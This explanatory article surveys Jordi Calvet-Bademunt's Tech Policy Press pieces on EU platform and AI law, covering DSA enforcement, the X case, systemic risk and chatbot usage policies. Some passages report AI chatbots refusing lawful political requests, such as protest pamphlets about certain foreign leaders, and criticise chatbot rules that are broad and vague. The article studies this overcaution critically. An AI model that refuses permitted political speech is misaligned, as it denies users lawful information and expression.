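# Jordi Calvet-Bademunt's Tech Policy Press articles on AI regulation and freedom of expression

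## The articles, the legal standards they use and his reports on EU enforcement

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt is a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that researches and argues for protecting freedom of expression. He studies how laws on online platforms and artificial intelligence affect what people may say and read, especially in the European Union. According to The Future of Free Speech's *Jordi Calvet-Bademunt*, he trained in law and business in Barcelona, earned further degrees at the College of Europe in Bruges and at Harvard, and has about a decade of experience at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body, and in European law firms.

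Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy, has run eleven articles by Calvet-Bademunt since October 2023. He wrote seven alone, three with Joan Barata, a legal scholar of free expression, and one with Jacob Mchangama, the think tank's executive director. Four are roundups of enforcement news under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. *Digital Services Act Roundup* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024) covered the period up to January 2024, and Calvet-Bademunt continued the series alone in April, May and August 2024. A fifth article, *DSA Showdown* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2024), explains the case against Elon Musk's social network X. The other six are policy arguments, the latest of which is *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, 2025).

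| Date | Article | Co-author | Thesis, or subject of a factual piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Critique of a European Commission study on Russian disinformation | Joan Barata | The study's approach to systemic risk is a worry for freedom of expression |
| 8 Feb 2024 | *Digital Services Act Roundup: July 2023 – January 2024* | Joan Barata | Enforcement has begun, with 24 requests for information and one formal proceeding |
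| 10 Apr 2024 | *Digital Services Act Roundup: February – March 2024* | – | The Commission opens two more proceedings and asks six companies about generative AI |
| 7 May 2024 | *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* | – | AI companies should adopt free speech as a standard for their own rules |
| 29 May 2024 | *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* | Joan Barata | Both laws bear on generative AI, and their systemic-risk duties matter for speech |
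| 30 May 2024 | *Digital Services Act Roundup: April – May 2024* | – | Three new proceedings, against Meta and TikTok |
| 17 Jul 2024 | *DSA Showdown* | – | The findings against X are narrower than either the press or Musk made out |
| 6 Aug 2024 | *Digital Services Act Roundup: June – July 2024* | – | The first preliminary findings under the DSA |
| 4 Nov 2024 | *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era* | – | The AI Act's Code of Practice is a pivotal moment for protecting expression |
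| 2 Apr 2025 | *The AI Election Panic* | – | Policies driven by fear of AI in elections could limit free expression |
| 14 Nov 2025 | *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* | Jacob Mchangama | European regulators should seek a plurality of AI models, not neutral output from each |

In June 2026 The Future of Free Speech still listed the November 2025 article as his latest for the outlet.

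### Article 19 and the three-part test

The articles base their arguments on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and in any medium. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that although a chatbot has no rights under the covenant, the person reading its answer does, so a law that suppresses the answer can interfere with that person's freedom to receive information. They add that this argument gains weight as chatbots replace search engines. They also cite the European Court of Human Rights, which has long held that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock, or disturb."

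Article 19 allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction passes three tests. It must be set out in law clearly enough for people to know in advance what it forbids. It must serve an aim listed in the covenant: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means that no milder measure would work and that the loss of speech is not out of scale with the gain.

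An invented example shows how the parts of the test work separately. Suppose a government decrees, a month before an election, that chatbots must not produce "harmful political content." This fails the test of clear law. Nobody can tell beforehand whether the phrase covers a satirical poem, a false bribery charge or an accurate summary of a minister's conviction, so the official who applies the decree decides afterwards. The government then redrafts the decree to ban any chatbot statement that could lose the governing party votes. This wording is clearer, but keeping a party in office is not one of the listed aims. In a third draft, the government cites public order, fearing riots at polling stations, and bans every chatbot answer about the election. The rule is clear and the aim is legitimate, but the ban blocks information about opening hours and party programs along with any calls to violence.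 A ban on incitement alone would serve the same aim while restricting far less speech, so the third draft fails on necessity.

The covenant binds the states that have ratified it, including every EU member and the United States. The EU itself has not joined, but its institutions are bound by its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which sets a similar test for limits on rights. Article 19 does not bind companies, so OpenAI or X can forbid lawful speech on its service without breaching the covenant. Under non-binding UN principles from 2011, however, businesses should respect human rights.

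Article 19 supports a legal objection to a statute, but only a request that a company change its usage policy, which is why the title of the May 2024 article says that developers "should commit" to free speech. The harder cases arise when a law doesn't order a company to delete lawful speech but gives it good reason to. Much of Calvet-Bademunt's criticism of EU law concerns such cases.

### What the two EU laws regulate

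The DSA entered into force in November 2022 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It regulates how services handle content, while other EU and national laws define which content is illegal. Its duties grow with a service's role and size, an approach that the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024) calls "layered responsibilities." An ordinary platform must, for instance, let users report illegal content. A very large online platform (VLOP), with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population), must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, undergo yearly audits, keep a public archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. The services designated as very large include American, Chinese and European ones (Peers 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises VLOPs and very large search engines, while national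 authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise the rest.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and models. It bans a few uses, sets safety duties for systems in high-risk fields such as hiring, and requires some disclosure, for example that a deepfake is artificial. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties, and those with the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, which the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) define differently. Model providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Both laws can apply to the same product. For example, a chatbot built into a social network runs on a model covered by the AI Act and is part of a platform covered by the DSA.

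### Five steps of enforcement

The four roundups follow the DSA through its first year of enforcement. They are factual, with little of the argument found in his other articles. The first says it relies on official press releases from the Commission, the EU's courts and interested parties. Press releases give the topic of an inquiry but seldom the questions asked, so the series is a good record of the steps the Commission announced but a poor basis for judging whether it took them fairly.

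The Commission first designates a service that passes the user threshold as a very large online platform (VLOP), and the stricter duties begin about four months later. By January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata counted 22 designated platforms and search engines, run by 17 companies. The Commission designated Shein, an online fashion retailer, in April 2024, giving it until the end of August to comply.

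The Commission can then send a request for information. The first roundup reported 24 of these. Of the Commission's actions up to then, 17 concerned researchers' access to data, eight mentioned the protection of minors and six used the term "illegal content." Several also touched on "lawful but awful" content, the roundup's term for speech that is legal but that many people find objectionable. These were a small share of the actions, but they are the ones that worry a free-speech organization. The pace then rose, with Euronews (2025) reporting about 100 requests and nine new formal proceedings for the 2024 reporting period.

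Calvet-Bademunt reported that in March 2024 the Commission asked Meta, X, TikTok, Snap, Microsoft and Google how they were mitigating the risks of generative AI. It named false information from chatbots ("hallucinations"), the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Within weeks, it sent X and Microsoft further requests on generative AI. The Commission's election guidelines, also issued in March, recommended labeling deepfakes. They were not binding, but a company that ignored them had to prove that its own measures worked as well. If the Commission was not convinced, it could send another request or open a formal case.

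A request can lead a company to change its product without any case. LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups after a request about advertising based on sensitive personal data.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings, which give it the power to impose interim measures. By the summer of 2024 it had opened six, two each against TikTok and Meta and one each against X and the marketplace AliExpress. One of the TikTok cases concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission announced that it intended to suspend the rewards, and TikTok soon suspended them itself. In August, the Commission accepted TikTok's commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and closed the case (Cullen International, 2024).

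A case that does not end this way moves on to preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's provisional view that the company has broken the law. The company may read the file and reply. The Commission then makes its decision and, if it confirms the breach, can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When the fourth roundup appeared on 6 August 2024, only X had received preliminary findings and no company had received a decision.

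### The case against X

X was the first company to go through all five steps. The Commission designated it on 25 April 2023, when it had 112 million monthly users in the EU (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*). On 12 October, days after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Commission sent X a request for information, along with a letter from Commissioner Thierry Breton that alarmed free-speech groups. It opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 and sent its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024.

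In his article, published five days later, Calvet-Bademunt compares the areas the Commission had said it would investigate with those in the findings. The table below adds the decision of December 2025.

| Area under investigation (DSA article) | What the duty requires | Preliminary findings, July 2024 | Fine, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk (34 and 35) | Assess and mitigate large-scale harms, here from illegal content and "information manipulation" | No | No |
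| Notice and action (16) | Let users report illegal content, and tell them the outcome and how to contest it | No | No |
| Deceptive interface (25) | Avoid designs that mislead users | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisement repository (39) | Keep a searchable public archive of advertisements | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' access to data (40) | Give qualified researchers adequate access | Yes | Yes |

The Commission set out three complaints in *Commission sends preliminary findings to X* (2024). The first was that X misled people about who was behind an account by selling its blue checkmark, once a sign that Twitter had verified an account, to anyone who subscribed. The second was that design features and access barriers made X's advertisement archive unfit for its purpose. The third was that X forbade researchers to scrape public data, while its official data interface came with discouraging procedures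 or disproportionate fees.

None of these complaints would require X to remove a post. Calvet-Bademunt used this to dispute press reports that the Commission had charged X with "letting disinfo run wild." He wrote that the findings did not explicitly deal with information manipulation, which the Commission was still investigating. He was right, but the findings did concern the tools that researchers would use to look for disinformation. The transparency duties are partly meant to help outsiders study risks, and the Commission objected that X's archive hindered research into "emerging risks" from advertising.

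Calvet-Bademunt also criticized Musk's claim that the Commission had offered X an "illegal secret deal" to escape a fine by quietly censoring speech. He identified the alleged offer as part of the commitments process, which TikTok used a few weeks later. The DSA expressly lets a company offer binding measures to settle a case, and it requires the Commission to publish its decision on them. Such a deal would therefore be legal and eventually public. His only evidence of what the two sides had discussed was Breton's statement that X's own team had asked how a settlement would work, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He accepted part of the concern behind Musk's charge, because settlement talks can limit transparency and the Commission could abuse them to obtain more than the DSA requires, including limits on lawful speech.

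Later use of the process fits his description. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Meta avoided a fine by publicly pledging to make illicit posts easier to report. The DSA explicitly requires a reporting procedure, so this pledge is not an example of the abuse he had in mind.

### The fine and the open cases

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million on the three grounds from July 2024. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, identifies this as the first such decision under the law. On the checkmark, the Polish regulator UKE's summary, *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), explains that the DSA does not require platforms to verify their users, so X's fault was suggesting that it had. Within a day, Musk responded by calling for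 the abolition of the EU, as Hendrix (2025) noted in *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X*.

X's companies and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) gives reasons based on jurisdiction and company law. The government objects to the EU's reach over American firms and to the Commission treating Musk personally and his unrelated companies as part of the liable "provider." Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission replied that it had "a solid case" and would defend it in court.

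X has agreed to change two of the three practices. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to improve the advertisement archive and give eligible researchers free access to public data, according to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of weak auditing, but the Commission accepted it with clarifications and gave X six months to carry it out before an external audit.

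Calvet-Bademunt had urged the Commission to handle the systemic-risk part of the 2023 case "extremely carefully." On 26 January 2026, the Commission extended that part to the systems that choose which posts users see (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On the same day, it opened a new investigation into Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built and offers on X. X users had been using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and mitigated that risk, and whether X sent it a risk report before deploying the features, as the DSA requires.

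The Commission asked X about its generative AI risks in the spring of 2024, a request Calvet-Bademunt mentioned briefly in his July article. Yet Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. Writing on 3 December 2026, with the investigation still undecided, Vergnolle worries about the opposite failure from the one Calvet-Bademunt warned of, arguing that if the Commission cannot enforce the law over child sexual abuse images, it will hardly manage to do so over disinformation. The two positions are compatible, because Calvet-Bademunt objects to using systemic-risk duties against lawful speech, and these images are illegal.

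Meta faces a similar case. Also on 3 December, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta based on risk assessment and mitigation, which its 2024 findings against X did not cover (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The findings against Meta concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments.

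## Systemic risk in the DSA and the AI Act

Calvet-Bademunt makes the same main objection to both EU laws, and he developed it over three articles. Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023), in *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk*, aimed it at the rules for platforms. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, extended it to AI models. Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, added evidence from early enforcement and addressed the people then drafting the AI Act's Code of Practice. The argument has three premises:

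1. Both laws order companies to assess and mitigate "systemic risk," a term vague enough to cover lawful speech.
2. The European Commission, a political body, decides whether a company has done enough.
3. A company that fears a fine for doing too little will play safe and remove too much.

Calvet-Bademunt concludes that the duties can restrict lawful speech without any order from Brussels. This conclusion does not depend on the enforcer being political, since a vague duty backed by fines would make companies cautious under an independent regulator too. With a political enforcer, officials might also deliberately use the vagueness to restrict speech. While the DSA was still a bill, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression had already warned that its effect on human rights would depend on how clearly and narrowly lawmakers drafted it and on how independent the regulators were.

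### Two definitions

Article 34 of the DSA lists systemic risks without defining the term. Very large platforms and search engines must look for four groups of risk. The first is the spread of illegal content. The second is "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The third covers effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. The fourth covers gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being. Lawful posts can contribute to every group except the first.

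The AI Act does define systemic risk, and the May 2024 article quotes the definition in full. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models." High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market," either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, fundamental rights, people's health or safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain," from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

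| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Very large platforms and search engines | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Form | Open list of four groups of risk | One definition with several conditions |
| Where the risk comes from | The service's design, functioning or use | The model's "high-impact capabilities" |
| Effect on the EU market required | No | Yes |
| Freedom of expression | Named | Covered only as one of the "fundamental rights" |

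The AI Act is looser than the DSA about what counts as harm. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata call its reference to society as a whole "particularly vague, broad, and dependent on subjective values." But the Act is much stricter about where the harm must come from. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this makes the definition too narrow, because discrimination or false information can do wide damage without coming from a frontier model. They prefer the DSA's approach.

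### The report on Russian disinformation

The October 2023 article criticized the first report on systemic risk that the Commission published under the DSA. The report, which the nonprofit Reset prepared, applied the new risk rules to pro-Kremlin campaigns on social media. Barata and Calvet-Bademunt accepted that the EU must defend itself against such campaigns, but feared the report would set a precedent for how the Commission judges platforms.

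They first object to the report's use of an adapted version of the Rabat test to measure the severity of content. The test comes from a UN plan of action on incitement to hatred. International law requires states to prohibit such incitement, so the test allows less freedom of expression than applies elsewhere. Using it on propaganda and falsehoods extends that narrower protection to speech that isn't incitement.

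The report also defined "Kremlin-aligned" accounts broadly. An account could qualify by repeating the Kremlin's narratives in its own words, without any tie to the Russian state, and anything it published could contribute to a systemic risk. The content the report considered problematic included the "Z" war symbol, which three member states ban, and posts predicting a winter gas shortage in Europe or declaring Putin the victor in Ukraine. The report did not call for banning or demoting every aligned account, but it concluded that aligned accounts, like those the Kremlin backed, met its standard of severe and systemic risk.

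The third complaint is the most serious. The Rabat test includes the likelihood that speech will cause actual harm, but the report relied heavily on measures of visibility and reach, which don't show whether a post changed what anyone believed or did. The Commission could answer that the DSA covers "foreseeable" effects, so a platform doesn't have to wait for proof of damage. That would answer an objection under the DSA, but human-rights law requires a restriction to be necessary, which is hard to show without some evidence of harm.

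The report, though, was a limited indication of where enforcement was heading. It was a non-binding study, and the Commission's first findings against X, reached the following summer, did not include information manipulation.

### Chatbots between the two laws

The DSA regulates intermediaries, which transmit, temporarily store or host material that other people supply. In May 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata concluded that a standalone chatbot fits none of these three categories because it composes its answers itself. They found the boundary less clear where a chatbot searches the web, or where a search engine puts an AI-written answer above its links, as Google had just begun to do. Hacker and colleagues have since reported that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search function under the DSA.

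Building a chatbot into a platform, as X has done with Grok, can change how the DSA applies. The DSA's hosting rules do not cover private messages, so in principle they would not cover a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot on a social network either. If the user publishes the result, the user has the same liability as for any other post, and the platform normally has the same protection. The two authors thought this protection was less certain if the platform's own AI tool had significantly changed what the user wrote.

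The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold depends only on the computing power used in training, regardless of what the model writes. In 2024, commentators put OpenAI's GPT-4, and perhaps Google's Gemini, above it.

If a very large platform meets its risk duties under the DSA, the AI Act presumes that a model built into the platform meets its corresponding duties too, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Calvet-Bademunt's worry is more pressing for built-in chatbots than for standalone ones, because the platform must assess the DSA's longer list of risks, including those to civic discourse and elections. The AI Act's restriction to frontier capabilities does not narrow that duty.

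### Breton's statements and letters

The November 2024 article tries to show that the danger is real, and nearly all its evidence concerns Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA until September 2024. The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, belonged to the same Commission department.

During riots in France in the summer of 2023, Breton warned that platforms which failed to act against problematic content risked closure under the DSA. He softened this after 66 civil society organizations protested. That October he sent letters about the war between Israel and Hamas to Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube. In Calvet-Bademunt's view, the letters treated disinformation as equivalent to illegal content, although the law does not generally forbid disinformation. In early 2024 Politico reported, citing four unnamed officials, that Breton had wanted an investigation into how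 X was handling the war. In August 2024, a month before he resigned, he warned X that the Commission was monitoring content that might incite violence, hate and racism, including "debates and interviews in the context of elections." The warning came shortly before Elon Musk's live-streamed conversation with Donald Trump.

This is strong evidence for the premise about a political enforcer, because a commissioner repeatedly invoked the law, in public and outside its formal procedures, against categories that included lawful speech. It is much weaker evidence for the conclusion. Calvet-Bademunt does not identify a lawful post that a platform removed because of Breton, and the protests made Breton retreat at least once. Informal pressure may work because it leaves no decision to point to, but showing this would require figures on how platforms' removals changed after each letter, and the article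 includes none.

The May article also cites the French state's blocking of TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory, during riots that month. The block shows that a European government will cut off a platform in a crisis, but it doesn't show that the Commission would do so through risk duties.

### The protest leaflet

In the November article, Calvet-Bademunt asks whether content that promotes a protest or criticizes the government would be a systemic risk under the AI Act. He leaves the question open, as if the Act allowed either answer, but he quotes only the middle of its definition of systemic risk. He leaves out the opening words, which limit the definition to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the closing words about the value chain. His article with Barata had quoted both five months earlier.

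Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet calling people to a march against a pension reform. Small, old models can write that leaflet, as can anyone with a word processor. Any risk it poses therefore doesn't meet the requirement, in the words Calvet-Bademunt left out, that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models.

The leaflet also does badly on the other conditions. A single leaflet has no significant impact on the EU market if that phrase means an economic effect. Hacker and colleagues favor a broader reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the market. Political harms count more easily on that reading, but a single march would still hardly qualify. A leaflet also doesn't spread from product to product along the value chain, though a model's tendency to write leaflets does. The risk could therefore meet this condition if it were redescribed as models helping people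 to organize protests, but the first condition would still exclude it. Criticism of a government fails for the same reasons.

The leaflet is therefore a bad example, because the missing words settle the question Calvet-Bademunt asks about it. But they do not settle every such question. Suppose a frontier model holds millions of conversations, adapts its argument to each listener and brings large crowds out against a government. That might well depend on the most advanced capabilities, and it could spread through many products, yet every message could be lawful and even true. In this case the definition gives a provider little help in telling a systemic risk from effective campaigning, and Calvet-Bademunt's complaint about vagueness holds.

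Models do sometimes refuse to write such leaflets. PBS News' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In the study, Anthropic's Claude agreed to make a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined for the king of Thailand, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and China's leader. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to make a flyer against the Thai king. Companies can therefore end up with models that are too cautious about protest, as Calvet-Bademunt feared, but these cases point to specific speech laws abroad and not to the EU's definition of systemic risk.

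### Is the DSA content-agnostic?

The Commission usually responds to charges of censorship by saying that the DSA is content-agnostic and regulates a platform's systems, such as its recommendations, advertising and complaint procedures, not what people say there. Some legal scholars treat this as a limit on the Commission's power. Martin Husovec argues in *The Digital Services Act's Red Line* (2024) that the Commission may not use risk mitigation to create new bans on lawful content, because that decision belongs to legislatures.

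The text of the law partly supports this reply. Platforms must assess effects on freedom of expression, so excessive removal can itself be a systemic risk. Under the DSA's preamble, they should also give particular consideration to freedom of expression when they choose their measures. The Commission and the national regulators again stressed the protection of fundamental rights in a joint report of November 2025, according to Brussels Signal's *EU 'disregards censorship concerns' in review of online policing law* (2025), a critical account whose title gives the opponents' view.

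But the risk list is partly about content. It names elections and public health, and Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) point out in an early draft that the preamble mentions disinformation campaigns as a threat to public health. A platform could respond with a content-neutral measure, such as slowing down the resharing of every post, or it could demote posts that question a vaccine. The Commission's own report on Russia sorted accounts by the narratives they repeated. Husovec's limit would stop the Commission from demanding content-based measures, but a nervous company could still choose them.

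The Oversight Board's *Why Freedom of Expression Must Be the Centerpiece of Systemic Risk Assessments* (2025) discusses this incentive problem and links to the October 2023 article. The Board warns that an unclear term may lead to overly broad readings and arbitrary enforcement, and so encourage excessive restrictions on speech. It recommends that platforms apply the three-part test to their mitigation measures and consider human rights under every kind of risk instead of in a separate category.

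This support comes from an experienced body, though its work is tied to a company the DSA regulates. The Board is also warning about what might happen. In the platforms' first risk reports, it found mostly a checklist exercise, in which companies went through the listed categories and seldom said whether they had discovered new risks or introduced new measures. That is a poor result for the DSA, but it is not the widespread removals that the third premise leads one to expect. The reports would be unlikely to show such removals, however, since the Board also complains that they contain little data on moderation errors and appeals.

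The Future of Free Speech describes its work as influential in the law's implementation and says that the board of EU regulators cited it in a first report on systemic risks. The citation shows that the regulators read the work, but not that it changed what they do.

### The Code of Practice

In his November article, Calvet-Bademunt called the drafting of the Code a "pivotal moment" for free expression. He expected providers to follow the voluntary Code closely, because they would gain little by departing from it to protect unpopular speech. He complained that the Commission's consultation had mentioned fundamental rights without naming freedom of expression.

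Calvet-Bademunt wanted the drafters to consider freedom of expression when they identified risks, and to restrict models only as much as necessary. He preferred counterspeech and debunking to censorship as responses to misinformation and hate speech. He also wanted researchers and journalists to be able to use models to study controversial subjects, and users to be free to explore political ones.

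The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. The law firm page WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agrees with him about the incentive, noting that providers who stay outside may face closer scrutiny. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

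- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Three of these have little to do with political speech. The fourth is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The model that talks millions of people into marching is much closer to this than the protest leaflet, which is far from it. Whether the model qualifies would depend on whether it had distorted people's beliefs or merely persuaded them.

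Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from a list of examples. The list includes risks to freedom of expression and information, so Calvet-Bademunt got the explicit mention he had asked for. It also includes risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content." The list doesn't rank these risks, so a provider could see refusing a lawful political request as a threat to free expression, or see granting it as a source of radicalizing content.

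In November 2025, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt objected to the words "hateful" and "radicalising". They argued that such poorly defined words could cover legitimate debate about immigration, Gaza or gender identity, and asked the EU to narrow or remove the systemic-risk provisions in both laws. They were right that the words are loose, but a provider must check each example on the list against the definition of systemic risk before it counts as one. Under the Code, the first essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

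The words that Calvet-Bademunt left out of his November 2024 article thus helped to narrow the Code. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that early drafts of the Code also listed infringements of fundamental rights as a risk. Hacker and colleagues' early draft describes a struggle in the working groups over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or to give equal weight to harms such as discrimination. One argument for the narrower list was that discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models, since ordinary ones can discriminate too. Hacker and colleagues regret the outcome, which they see as a gap in the protection of rights. Someone who fears that companies will police political speech in the name of society as a whole would mostly welcome that gap.

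### Enforcement and his later view

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine their providers only since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short a time to show how the Commission will interpret the definition. The clearest support for his forecast came from the Dutch data protection regulator, which suggested in October 2025 that chatbots' biased voting advice might breach the Act and sent its findings to the Commission. The Commission used the DSA in the Grok case, against sexualized images that nobody defends as political speech.

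Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) raised concerns about the EU's "poorly defined" systemic-risk provisions but still ranked it second of six jurisdictions for protecting free speech in generative AI, just behind the United States. Drawing on research covering 12 countries and regions, Calvet-Bademunt (2026) wrote in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that governments often control what models can generate without passing new AI laws, by applying older ones on matters such as national security and propaganda against the state.

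In his 2026 chapter on the EU, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Calvet-Bademunt on AI and Free Expression in the EU* (2026), Calvet-Bademunt still objects to vagueness. He argues that open-ended provisions mix concrete risks with loosely defined worries about disinformation and abstract harm to society, which invites misguided enforcement and self-censorship. He now also credits the AI Act with some protection for expression, because it prohibits the untargeted scraping of images for facial recognition databases and restricts real-time biometric identification by the police. He now puts more of the blame on Europe's readiness to restrict contentious speech, particularly under hate speech rules, and on courts that have often failed to correct the excesses.

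## The content rules of AI companies

Even without pressure from regulators, a company can keep lawful speech out of its chatbot by writing strict rules. Calvet-Bademunt (2024) worries in *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* that a few companies may end up writing those rules for everyone.

Calvet-Bademunt begins with the British, American and EU competition authorities, which in spring 2024 were all looking into whether a handful of firms would control generative AI. Their concern was economic, and he adds that the same firms would influence what millions of people write and read. He imagines Google's Gemini helping Gmail users draft messages that favor certain viewpoints and refusing to help with others, or Microsoft's Copilot doing the same in Word.

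An AI company that sets content rules has to balance speech against safety and equality, and someone will object to whatever balance it chooses. When Calvet-Bademunt wrote, Gemini had just made news by generating images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which some commentators called "woke" and others blamed on a botched attempt to correct bias. On social media, after Hamas's attack of October 2023, many groups wanted platforms to act against antisemitic posts, while Human Rights Watch found that Meta was silencing pro-Palestinian voices. Calvet-Bademunt proposes that AI companies use human-rights standards to settle such disputes. Constitutions and treaties around the world already contain these standards, and a former UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression had recommended them to internet companies.

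Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers are an awkward example here, because the three-part test applies to restrictions on speech and Gemini had not refused anything. It had drawn something its users didn't ask for, and a clearer hate-speech rule might not have prevented that.

He also argues that the companies' current usage policies fail the human-rights standards, so the companies should adopt the standards voluntarily. Their rules should be public, clear and detailed, and each restriction should have a solid justification and go no further than necessary. The rules could differ by product, with stricter ones for a tool that automatically posts comments on Facebook than for a private chatbot. Companies could also set a minimum standard for everyone and let users add their own filters.

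### The 2024 review of six chatbots

The evidence that the policies fail comes from Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024). On 8 January 2024 they collected the terms and usage policies of six free chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Inflection's Pi, Cohere's Coral and AI21 Labs' chatbot. They treated each policy as if it were a law and asked whether a user could tell what it forbade.

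For hate speech, they used four questions from the UN rapporteur: which groups the rule protects, what harm justifies it, what kind of content it bans, and whether some users, such as journalists, are exempt. None of the six companies answered any of the four precisely enough. For misinformation, they asked whether the policy defined the term and whether it named the harm, and all six companies failed both. Pi's policy banned "content that may spread misinformation" without further explanation. Cohere offered a definition, but it covered "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures," and the two authors feared that such a rule could enforce an official narrative.

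They tested legitimacy and necessity only for the hate-speech rules, and again no company passed. They argued mainly that chatbots should need fewer restrictions than social media, because a chatbot's answer normally goes only to the person who asked for it, while a hateful post reaches people who didn't. Yet the chatbots' rules were broader. Eight large social media platforms protected an average of 12 characteristics by 2020, while most of the chatbot policies named no groups and so covered hatred of anyone.

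The review is too strict when it faults Anthropic and Cohere for protecting groups beyond nationality, race, ethnicity and religion without explaining why. Those four categories come from treaty provisions on the incitement that states *must* prohibit. Article 19 allows further restrictions to protect the rights of others, so a rule against inciting violence toward disabled people could well be permissible. By 2025 the think tank had relaxed its position and accepted a list from the French company Mistral AI that includes gender, sexual orientation and disability.

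### Google's rule under the three-part test

In January 2024 Google banned "content that promotes or encourages hatred," a rule that fails the test of clarity. It doesn't specify whom the hatred must target, so a poem cursing a dictator or a chant against a rival football club might break it. A novelist also can't tell whether Gemini may write a racist character's speech, and a teacher can't tell whether it may summarize Nazi propaganda.

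It also states no aim. The aim could be to prevent violence against a minority, which protects the rights of others, but that would not justify banning the poem or the chant.

To pass the necessity test, Google would have to show that milder measures don't work, such as adding context to an answer or leaving enforcement to the platform where the user publishes the text. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama think most limits on hate speech belong on those platforms. Suppose Google instead banned text urging violence or discrimination against people because of their race, religion or another listed trait, said that the purpose was to protect those people's rights, and exempted fiction, research and reporting. That rule would do well on clarity and aim and have a much better chance on necessity, though Google would still need some evidence that it worked.

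### What the chatbots refused in 2024

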